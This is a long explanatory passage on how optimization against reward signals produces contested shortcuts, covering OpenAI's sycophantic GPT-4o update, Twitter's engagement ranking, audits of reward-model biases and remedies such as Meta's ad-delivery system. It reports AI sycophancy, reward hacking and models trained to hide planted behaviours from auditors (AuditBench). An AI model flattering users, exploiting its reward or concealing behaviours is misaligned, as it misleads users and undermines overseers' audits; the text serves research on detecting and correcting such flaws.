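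OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company adds together several reward signals, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

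A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 points on user feedback. If feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.7 points. If it makes up 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points. Training switches from discouraging flattery to encouraging it when the weight on feedback passes one-third, even if users give the same feedback as before. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

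The company then tested the model in several ways before release:

- The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
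- The expert testers, who talk to each model to get a feel for it, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the chatbot update because its metrics were favorable, despite testers' unease. It now calls this the wrong decision. The A/B test could hardly have shown whether the testers were right, since it measured almost the same thing as the new reward.

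Later reporting suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI implied. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees told the *New York Times* for a November 2025 article that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had thought before the release that the new version was too eager to validate people. The newspaper also reported that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. In both accounts, some staff had misgivings, but favourable user data outweighed them.

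By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

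The update is the closest real-world parallel to the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up clicks, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. OpenAI saw a noticeable increase in flattery over the previous version, but several things had changed between the two. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it has not published a test that removes only the thumbs-up signal.

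The model already flattered users before the update, so the optimizer seems to have made an existing behavior more common. The model may have picked up some of this behavior in its imitation stage, when it was trained on example responses from people and earlier models. Nobody instructed it to flatter. Outsiders can't check any of this because they don't have the two versions' training data or the A/B test results. They also can't tell how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

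### What Twitter users said they preferred

OpenAI mistakenly treated what users click on as what they want. Milli and colleagues tested that assumption on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and shares. In February 2023, the researchers collected the posts that the algorithm showed to about 800 users. At the same time, they collected the latest posts from the accounts each user followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. The users then answered questions about both sets in random order.

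Because each person rated both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

Users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not for political posts. The algorithm therefore served people reasonably well on most subjects but failed on the one where its choices were most divisive, and an average over all posts would have hidden that. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it also risked showing people fewer views from the other side.

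The chronological feed is a useful baseline but not a neutral one, because it favours accounts that post often. Among the first ten posts in each feed, Reuters appeared 518 fewer times under the algorithm and the *New York Times* 394 fewer. Some of that drop may be because news organizations post all day. Partisan commentators on both sides were among the accounts that appeared more often under the algorithm.

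The algorithm probably learned to show more angry posts because people had written them for their own reasons and they attracted the replies and shares it was optimizing for. But one result in the same data may have a different cause. Posts by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared 1,236 more times under the algorithm than in the chronological feed, while the next most amplified account gained 144 appearances. Musk had an enormous following and a lot of publicity, so high predicted engagement could explain some of his lead. An instruction to promote the owner's posts would produce the same pattern, and auditors who see only which posts appear can't distinguish between the two explanations.

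## Tests of methods for anticipating and detecting contested shortcuts

A company's engineers can learn much more than outsiders about where a tactic came from, because they have the example data, the score, and copies of the model from before and after training. Researchers have tested several ways of using that access. Most of the tests involved flaws that nobody would defend, such as padding or gibberish, so the success rates only roughly indicate how often the same methods would catch a contested shortcut.

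### Lists and example data

The easiest precaution is to list the tactics people already use to raise the same score. For an advertising program, the list would start with false scarcity, fake discounts and invented reviews. The list will have gaps, since even Chen and colleagues' merged catalogue of deceptive designs had them.

Engineers can then search the example data for the tactics on the list. For Promptist, a few minutes of counting artists' names in that data would have shown that the program was about to learn to add them to prompts.

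Software can also search the data without a list. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model batches of examples without their labels and asked it to suggest recurring surface patterns. The model wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers could count how often the pattern occurred under each label. They kept a pattern only if it was associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.

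They tried this on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, without telling the program which biases to look for. It found several that earlier researchers had reported, including length, heavy formatting and apologetic refusals. In one of the six subsets, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. In a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, the surviving patterns included mentions of six of the eight identity groups that the dataset tracks, but not the other two, men and women. A classifier trained on those comments could learn to treat a mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, a shortcut many people would object to.

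A pattern in the data may have no effect on a model that learns from it. Ravuru and Srivastava checked this for their text classifiers by editing each pattern out and measuring how much the prediction changed. Of ten patterns in a dataset about logical inference, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. For film reviews, editing out the patterns made no significant difference in any of 13 tests. The researchers didn't run this check on the chatbot answers, so those patterns may or may not affect a reward model.

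The method also detects only patterns that a rule about the text can describe. A line of code can find "Only 2 left!" but can't determine whether more desks are in stock.

### Counterfactual audits

A counterfactual audit tests the score directly. For example, the furniture shop's engineers could add "Only 2 left!" to five advertisements, change nothing else, and score both versions of each.

| Advertisement | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Difference |
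|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 1.2 | 2.1 | +0.9 |
| Bookcase | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Armchair | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Bed | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Lamp | 1.1 | 1.5 | +0.4 |

The average difference of half a point estimates how much the phrase raises the reward model's score. Five pairs are too few to be sure, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1. The engineers should also try a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "In 3 colours". If that adds half a point too, the model probably just scores longer texts higher.

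The comparison of matched faces that revealed racial preferences in image scores worked in the same way. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an audit of whether a reward model favoured answers containing the word "AI". A language model answered 1,000 prompts with and without the word. Answers containing it scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for the others, and scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs.

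An auditor has to suspect a word before testing it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to suggest what to test. It read answers with their scores and proposed features that the reward model might reward. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, and the most promising candidates went through further rounds of variation. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it.

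The researchers searched 20 topics for biases in a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. They found 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics, and ten held up on new data. One was a preference for triple spaces between words. Others look more like contested shortcuts. When users asked about made-up events, the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. When users wanted help with something unethical, it favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

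Wang and colleagues also planted biases to see what the first step of their search would miss. This step worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers already had the feature, and could propose only features that appeared in at least some of them. It would therefore tend to miss a tactic that the model rarely uses before training. The later rounds help a little. For example, the search found triple spaces by varying an idea that came from a single typo.

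In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preferences. Given two answers with different scores, this explainer suggests behaviours that might explain the gap. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer suggestions that had passed over those that had failed.

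Editing in both directions guards against a common error. A language model that adds a behaviour to a clumsy answer may accidentally polish it, which could raise the score whatever the behaviour was. The same polish would tend to raise the score when the model removes the behaviour, so the suggestion would fail that test. The two tests don't protect against a preference for length, because adding a behaviour usually lengthens an answer and removing it shortens the answer. He and colleagues could only instruct the editing model to keep the length about the same.

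On 300 new pairs of answers, between 38% and 48% of the explainer's suggestions passed both tests, depending on the models involved. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without the extra training, and 19% to 23% for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes, which suggests that such lists leave out many relevant attributes. But more than half of the trained explainer's suggestions failed at least one test, so engineers need to run the edits before believing any of them.

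The researchers used 50 pairs scored by one reward model to identify six suspect preferences. Most were for kinds of padding and polish. A more worrying one was for precise statements of uncertainty. In the printed example, the edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no support in the question. A chatbot trained on that score might learn to invent such figures.

### Predicting which habits will spread

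Training won't necessarily make a tactic more common just because the tactic raises the score. Suppose the rewriting program usually drops "20% off", which is worth 0.8 points, to make room for "Only 2 left!". The counterfactual audit finds that the scarcity phrase adds 0.5 points, but texts with the phrase score 0.3 points lower than the texts they would replace, so training will at first make the phrase rarer.

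In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a check that engineers can run before training. They sample outputs from the untrained model, average the scores of those that show the tactic, and compare that average with the scores of competing outputs. If the tactic scores higher, they predict it will spread.

The experiments trained robots with a reward model that scored their behavior from camera footage. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Two standard checks would have missed this problem, because the reward model separated successes from failures well overall and the robot was succeeding more often. Most failures were feeble attempts that received low scores, but opening the wrong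 drawer scored far higher.

The check's prediction held in all nine studies where the researchers ran it. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. Nobody would defend this kind of error, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether a behavior is contested. It should work for any tactic that engineers know to look for and can recognize in the untrained model's output.

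### Over-optimizing on purpose

Engineers who don't know what to look for can train a disposable copy of the model for much longer than they would train the real one, then read its output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an accidental example, in which a reward model had learned to give apologies high scores and the chatbot trained on it apologized so persistently that training collapsed.

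Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how often over-optimization exposes a reward model's errors in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained language models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In a simulated setting, for about 8% of prompts, this produced a response that the reward model overrated. With three leading reward models and human judges, the figure was between 18% and 24%.

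They did much better by training a model to write responses that the reward model under test scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Human judges agreed that 79% to 100% of the resulting responses were overrated. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

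For contested shortcuts, the ranking of the two methods might be reversed. Bukharin and colleagues counted only low-quality responses as successes. Over-optimized models often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and the researchers counted these as failures of the test. But the furniture shop's engineers would want the test to find a good advertisement with a quirk, such as a claim that stock is low. The method with two reward models would miss it if both scored the phrase highly, and the researchers concede that the method misses errors the two models share.

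Abdel Magid and colleagues ran noise optimization for an unusually long time, which made the change in people's race hard to miss. This is the best evidence that over-optimization can expose contested tactics. Such a test shows the direction in which optimizing for a score changes the results, but it exaggerates how much a normal amount of optimization would change them.

The engineers also have to read the output, because watching the score may not be enough. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), simulated robots trained for 500 extra steps against a learned model of their environment. One robot's real performance fell from 329 to 150 while its predicted performance rose from 372 to 373. Audits with sample sizes of two or four never detected this kind of damage, and those with a sample size of eight detected it two-thirds of the time on one task and never on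 the other.

### Counting before and after training

Comparing a model's output before and after training shows directly whether optimization made a tactic more common. Suppose engineers give a prompt optimizer 1,000 plain requests before reinforcement learning and the same 1,000 afterwards. It names an artist in 120 of its prompts before and 160 after, a rise from 12% to 16%. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples of this size is

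√(0.12 · 0.88 / 1000 + 0.16 · 0.84 / 1000) ≈ 0.0155,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that on either side, so the true rise is probably between 1 and 7 points.

Using the same requests both times can make the estimate more precise. Suppose 90 requests gained a name, 50 lost one, and the rest didn't change. The standard error is then √(90 + 50 − 40² / 1000) / 1000, or 1.2 points, and the interval narrows to 1.7–6.3 points.

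Engineers need far more examples to detect rare tactics. If the model names no artists in the first 1,000 prompts, its true rate of naming them could still be as high as 0.3%, so the engineers couldn't be sure that it had discovered the tactic during training. El and Zou found that misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. An engineer comparing two separate samples would need at least 18,000 texts in each to distinguish a rise that small from chance.

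An engineer who doesn't know which words to count, and so compares the frequencies of 1,000 words before and after training, can expect about 50 "significant" differences at the usual 5% threshold even if training changed nothing. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing every suspected difference on new data. One language model reads pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. Another tries to use that description to identify which version wrote an unlabelled answer to a new prompt. The researchers then apply a statistical correction that limits the share of false discoveries.

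Pope and colleagues first gave one copy of a model an instruction to adopt a persona. In all 144 runs, covering 36 personas, at least one of the resulting descriptions identified the persona. This was an easy test, since a persona can affect almost every answer. The method also found unexpected effects of editing ten facts, some of them related to Albania, in a small Llama model. The edited model's answers drifted towards Albanian and Soviet politics and more often endorsed deception. A standard set of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change. They warn that their method may miss rare behaviour.

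*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman, using 1,000 prompts from real users. Neither of the two methods tested found the assumption. Few of the prompts could have elicited it, and even those seldom did. When comparing two versions of a Google model, the same methods detected an increase in tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers containing one had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

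*Diff Mining* (2026) introduces a way to look for changes that don't show up in a model's output. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word before and after training. If training made an artist's name a hundred times as likely, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the name probably wouldn't appear in the responses to a sample of 1,000 prompts. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the change, but outsiders usually can't see them.

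### Why a second score may agree

Checking a model's output with a second, independently trained score works well when the first score has an unusual bias. For example, four outside reward models more often scored the answers without "AI" higher. This check works less well when the bias is common. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted.

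Contested shortcuts are especially likely to pass a check by a second score, because the people whose ratings trained that score may like the results too. If users like pictures made with Rutkowski's name in the prompt, two accurate scores will both reward adding the name, and neither will measure what the painter thinks. A/B tests have the same weakness, as OpenAI found when users liked its flattering chatbot.

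### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers need models with known flaws to measure how often an audit succeeds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit this when asked. A language model acting as the investigator questioned each one and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

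Audits that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool, which had another model write many passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

The investigator reliably found flattery because the flattering models flattered everyone. It rarely found a model that gave researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, only positive feedback and treated other people normally. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of this model once it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue. The chatbots that targeted only 2% of users present the same difficulty, because an auditor who poses as an average user will rarely see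 the behaviour.

These success rates could be too low for real products. There is no particular reason to expect a chatbot that learned flattery from users' clicks to hide it, and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. Some of the planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their stated behaviour clearly enough for a fair test. A newer detection method worked on all seven. But the rates could instead be too high, because AuditBench's investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that planting a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than ordinary training.

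*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier game in which four teams of human auditors investigated a model that secretly exploited the biases of reward models. Three teams worked out what it was doing.

When nobody planted the flaws, researchers can report how many they found but not what fraction they missed. The ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed could be most of the biases in their reward model or a small fraction of them.

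### Deciding what to object to

Detecting a contested shortcut is of little use if nobody objects to it. Mo and colleagues, for example, saw that their prompt optimizer added artists' names and reported this as a useful discovery. Wang and colleagues' automatic search could also dismiss such a shortcut. It keeps only the features that its judge, Claude, rates as undesirable, so it would discard artists' names if Claude rated them as improving the answer. Inspecting the top-scoring strategies, as Beale and colleagues recommend, also depends on inspectors who can recognize an unethical one.

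A company could ask a panel to rate each tactic, but the ratings would depend on who was on the panel. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people who used social media more, or had seen more abuse online, tended to rate material as more harmful. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate it as less harmful.

Some ratings don't reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of two requests for stories about children tormenting a cat. The milder request received a harm rating of 100, while the one that asked for a description of the cat's injuries and decline received a 6. Asking the same people twice would expose slips like this but wouldn't settle a real disagreement, such as one between a painter whose name appears in thousands of prompts and the users who like the resulting pictures.

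## Tests of methods for excluding contested shortcuts

Suppose the furniture shop's engineers have found "Only 2 left!" in their program's output and agreed to remove it. They could change the score so that the phrase is no longer rewarded, exclude the phrase from the search, retrain one of the models involved, or leave the score, search and models unchanged and correct the results. Researchers have tested all four kinds of remedy, though often on flaws that nobody would defend. A common difficulty is that an optimizer that can no longer use one tactic switches to the most rewarding one still available.

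### Cutting a bias out of the score

A reward model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates the score from it. Fein and colleagues, who had found persistent biases in five reward models, tried to remove some of them without retraining. They took pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, and averaged the representations of the long answers and of the short ones. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents the feature. They then removed from each new representation h the part that points along p:

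corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, one for how well a text describes the desk and one for its urgency, and the score was their sum. A text at (3, 2) would beat a text at (4, 0) by 5 to 4. The correction sets urgency to zero, so the first text would lose by 3 to 4.

The method worked on fairly simple biases. To test for length bias, the researchers gave each reward model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to train that preference out, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The method reduced both biases. It also reduced the penalty on answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and,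 in three of the five models, the effect of an option's position in a list.

The correction failed on sycophancy. The reward models could answer the test questions when the user made no suggestion, but when the user suggested a wrong answer, they favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. No version of the correction reduced this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. The reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models also seemed too complex for a single direction to capture.

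False scarcity is probably closer to length than to sycophancy, because the phrase is easy to isolate. But the words are the same whether the shop has two desks left or four hundred, so the correction would also remove the reward for truthfully reporting low stock. Flattery and manipulation are harder to isolate because they overlap with warmth and persuasiveness, which a company may want to keep.

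In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons in a reward model whose activity rose or fell with one of five features of an answer: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the question. When the model scored a new answer, they fixed those neurons at their median values, as if all answers had the same amount of each feature. This changed less than 2% of the model's neurons.

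The neuron method also changed very little else. On pairs in which the better answer was shorter, the larger of the two reward models chose correctly 77.9% of the time before the correction and 78.0% afterwards. Simply subtracting 0.001 points per character raised that figure to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs in which the better answer was longer. For paragraph breaks, the neuron method made the corresponding result slightly worse.

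Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward model to choose training examples for a chatbot, which is closer to what an optimizer does with a score. The chatbot's answers became 20% longer with the uncorrected score, 19% longer with the corrected score, and 4% shorter with the simple penalty. The researchers emphasize that their method improved the chatbot's overall ratings without trade-offs, and in most comparisons it did. But an engineer who wants to eliminate a tactic needs to know how much of it remains after optimization.

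### Adding a score for defects

Engineers can also keep a flawed score and add another that penalizes the flaw. Hong and colleagues did this for the duplicated limbs and warped rackets in their generated pictures. Their added score, ArtifactReward, is the probability that a general vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the wording of the question with an automatic search, using about 200 labelled pictures. With the improved wording, ArtifactReward ranked a clean picture above a defective one in about 80% of pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing score they tested.

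One image model trained on the Human Preference Score alone averaged 0.45 for realism, as judged by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding ArtifactReward to the training raised the average to 0.58.

A score like this can't detect a tactic that leaves no visible defect. The improved question includes an instruction for the judge to ignore "any deliberate artistic styles", so a picture in Greg Rutkowski's style would pass if it had no visible defects, such as an extra arm. The instruction makes sense for finding defects, since a judge without it might penalize surreal paintings for their style.

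An added score could still cover such tactics if it used different evidence. A program that reads the prompt can penalize an artist's name that the user didn't type. Checking whether "Only 2 left!" is true requires the shop's stock records. A penalty for turning doctors White would have to be based on a batch of pictures, because a single picture of a White doctor is unobjectionable.

### Forbidden words and their substitutes

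The most direct way to keep a prompt optimizer from adding artists' names is to forbid them. The program sets the probability of each forbidden word to zero and divides the word's original probability among the remaining words. The rest of the optimization continues as before, so the optimizer can substitute other words for the forbidden names.

Suppose a prompt optimizer can end a prompt with Rutkowski's name, with "artstation" but no name, or with neither. The name adds 0.5 points to the reward and "artstation" adds 0.4. With a KL penalty weight of 0.2, the formula used earlier for Promptist's best policy gives these results.

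| Ending | Before optimization | Optimized | Optimized with names forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutkowski's name | 30% | 65% | 0% |
| "artstation", no name | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| Neither | 50% | 9% | 25% |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the ban nearly triples the use of "artstation", and the average reward falls only from 0.43 to 0.30. The substitution is plausible because Rutkowski and many other professional illustrators post their work on ArtStation, so the word can produce much of the same polished fantasy style. The genetic search that found a winning set of keywords without artists' names kept "trending on artstation" in the set. A later optimizer's prompts for a phoenix scored almost the same with and without Rutkowski's name.

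Engineers could measure how much of the name's effect the substitute reproduces by generating images of the same subjects with neither term, with each alone, and with both. If "artstation" alone produces most of the gain and the name adds little to it, the ban has mainly replaced one term with another that has a similar effect.

Whether that counts as success depends on what the artist objects to. Rutkowski complained that AI pictures carrying his name could bury his own work in search results, and a ban on the name would help with that. It would not help an illustrator who objects to competing with a model trained on her pictures, and it might spread the borrowing over thousands of people who are less able to notice it. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's false booking confirmations, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

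### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty keeps rare tactics rare, as the Promptist example showed. But it also penalizes removing tactics that the reference model already uses, because that moves the program away from the reference.

Suppose a prompt optimizer names artists in 30% of its prompts after the imitation stage, and the names make no difference to the score. The best policy under a KL penalty will still name them in 30% of prompts, whatever the penalty's weight. If the engineers then subtract half a point for every prompt with a name, the share falls to 3% with a KL weight of 0.2 but only to 21% with a KL weight of 1. Raising the KL weight would be sensible against a newly discovered tactic, but it makes one inherited from the imitation stage harder to remove.

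The engineers would do better to clean the reference first. For a program like Promptist, they could delete the artists' names from the example prompts, repeat the imitation stage, and use the result as the reference. The KL penalty would then discourage the optimizer from adding the names. Cleaning the examples would be less effective for an optimizer built on a large general-purpose language model, which can produce the names without any examples.

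### Weakening styles in the image model

Adding a name to a prompt doesn't help an optimizer if the image model ignores the name. Stability AI accidentally came close to this in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2 and users found that Rutkowski's name had much less effect than before. The main cause seems to have been a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts, and the company said it had not singled out artists for removal. By 2023, users had trained a small add-on file that restored his style. Developers can't make such a change permanent in a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can modify it.

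Companies that keep their models on their own servers can refuse requests for an artist's style instead of removing it from the model, as OpenAI does for living artists. The model can still produce the style, so an optimizer might learn which descriptions of brushwork and lighting avoid a refusal.

Researchers have also deliberately tried to erase artists' styles from image models. A typical method retrains the model until a prompt with the artist's name gives roughly the picture it would have given without the name. This usually works on ordinary prompts, though erasing one painter's style can damage the styles of similar painters. Later tests have also recovered erased styles with specially constructed inputs or a little further training. Many of those inputs are strings of numbers that no user could type, so an optimizer that writes readable prompts is a weaker threat. It would also search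 for the style only if the style raised its score.

### Removing gender from the inputs

Facebook's advertising tools provide a much larger test of removing information from a model. One tool, Lookalike Audiences, took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. In 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others over discrimination in housing advertisements. For housing, job and credit advertisements, it replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences, which also found similar users but did not consider age, gender, postcode, interests and several other attributes.

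Facebook kept the old tool for other advertisements, so Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues could compare the two in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men and women and ran the same advertisement for Google's search engine to the audiences each tool produced. When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% female and the new tool's was 91.2%.

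To measure racial skew, they checked how many people on large reference lists of North Carolina voters were in each audience. The new tool's audience based on Black voters included 62% of the active users on the Black reference list and 12% of those on the white one. The old tool's figures were 61% and 16%, so the change had not reduced the skew. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, which makes the racial result less certain than the one for gender. But *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* also found that both tools reproduced the racial make-up of an advertiser's list.

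The researchers then acted as an employer seeking people similar to its current staff. They generated millions of possible Facebook company email addresses, 11,000 of which matched users, and gave them to the new tool. The tool delivered a job advertisement to an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% when they gave it a list of random Americans. Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men.

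Prince and Schwarcz's argument about proxies predicts this outcome, and the tool's purpose makes it especially likely. If everyone on a list is a woman, much of what they have in common will be traits that distinguish women from men on Facebook, and the tool is designed to find more people with those traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not think Facebook built the tool incorrectly.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

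A second settlement, with the US government in 2022, addressed who actually received housing advertisements. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing those recipients, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing, paid a penalty of $115,054 (the maximum the law then allowed), and built the Variance Reduction System.

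The system compares two mixes of people. The first is the eligible mix, which is each group's share of all the advertisements shown over the previous 30 days to people in the advertiser's target audience. The second is each group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. The variance, measured separately for gender and race, is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

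If the eligible mix is half men and half women, and 40% of an advertisement's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. If women received 55% of all recent advertisement showings, the system aims to give them 55% of this one's showings, rather than half or their share of the local population.

The system changes the audience mix by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. Suppose a landlord bids $1 per click, Meta predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click, and the best rival offer is worth 2 cents per showing. Like the sawmill in the earlier example, the landlord reaches only men. Meta could more than double the bid for women, so that they also see the advertisement, but at a higher price to the landlord. Cutting the bid for men by more than a third would also remove the skew, but then nobody would see the advertisement.

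Meta's real system doesn't receive each viewer's race or gender. A model predicts whether raising or lowering the bid for a viewer will reduce the variance, and Meta estimates the racial mix from surnames and postcodes.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with low variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024.

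| Variance | Target, 300 or more showings | Achieved | Target, over 1,000 showings | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed as the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its underlying records.

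Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested Meta's mitigation system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the system reduced variance from above 10% in every pair to below 10% in every pair, and to below 5% in 15. In the 18 pairs used to measure gender, there was less to correct because variance was already below 5% in 15 without the system.

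The researchers couldn't see the eligible mix, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. Still, with the system on, advertisements as different as golf and hair products reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which is hard to explain unless the system works.

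### Meeting the target without helping anyone

The target counts showings instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement has no gender variance if 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The settlement also doesn't require that anybody see more advertisements. When the researchers advertised a hair product, which the platform would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black users and women, turning the system on reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six pairs, an effect called levelling down.

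Each advertisement also counts equally, no matter how many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. A company could meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the small advertisements, leaving most showings as skewed as before. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this, but it would be consistent with Guidehouse's figures for the share of compliant advertisements.

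Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States, which the settlement didn't require. The system seems to do much less for these advertisements than for housing. When Imana and colleagues ran a hair-product advertisement with the system off, 60–65% of the audience it reached was Black. The share was 43–44% when they labelled the advertisement as housing and 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement. They tested only one product on three audiences, but the results were consistent across all three.

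A Justice Department letter to the court gave 27 June 2026 as the end of the settlement's term, when court oversight was also due to end. Unless the court extended the term, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or meet its targets, although the Fair Housing Act still forbids discrimination.

### What exclusion costs

Forbidding a tactic that raises the score can't increase the highest score available. The loss in score is the difference between the best option with the tactic and the best one without it, which may be small if there is a good substitute. The company may still do better on its true goal if the score overstated the tactic's value, as it did with extra arms.

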